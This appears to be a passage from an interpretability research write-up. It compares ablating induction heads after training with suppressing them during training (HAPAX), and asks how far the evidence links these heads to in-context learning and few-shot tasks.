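The prefix-matching score and $\Delta_h$ rose during the same period of training. The models also ranked in the same order on both measures, with the highest values when the selected texts were repeated and the lowest when they were left out. The score was a good guide to when the model began to depend on this head for copying.

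The check covers one head in a model with only 24 heads, and both measurements use random tokens. Some agreement between them was likely because the researchers had chosen the texts for their effect on the head's contribution to the correct token's logit, which is close to what the ablation measures. In Pythia-160M, the same kind of intervention lowered one head's score by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, so following a single head in that model could mislead researchers about how well the whole model copies.

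Chen and colleagues found that in-context learning rose and fell with the head's score, and called this direct causal evidence for a link between the two. However, they measured in-context learning only by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the average loss on the first 50. HAPAX suggests that such measures mostly reflect repetition. The selected texts were also highly repetitive, so they may have strengthened other ways of predicting repeated text. The experiment supports a link between induction heads and lower loss late in a text, but it did not include few-shot tasks.

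### Ablation after training and suppression during it

Suppressing induction heads during training tests what a model can learn when those heads are weaker. The results can differ from those of ablation, which tests what an already trained model depends on, because a model still in training can develop other mechanisms.

If an ordinary model relies partly on induction heads to put verbs into the past tense, ablating them would lower its accuracy. But a model trained with weak induction heads might learn to do the task just as well using other heads. The HAPAX model's 78.8 percent accuracy on this task therefore does not show that the ordinary model reached 54.6 percent without help from induction heads. Likewise, a large drop in accuracy after ablation would not show that a model needs induction heads to learn the task.

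Testing this would require ablating the top induction heads of both models on the same few-shot tasks. Şahin and colleagues ablated these heads only on random repetition. The closest evidence comes from Yin and Steinhardt, who ablated induction heads but spared function-vector heads. This reduced average performance only slightly in their larger models. Their result and HAPAX both suggest that strong induction heads are not essential for many tasks that need new answers.

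Neither result settles the question for tasks with arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", where Crosbie and Shutova found some of their largest effects. HAPAX would be a poor way to test these tasks because it discourages the model from repeating labels. The model could score low for that reason even if it had learned which label was right.
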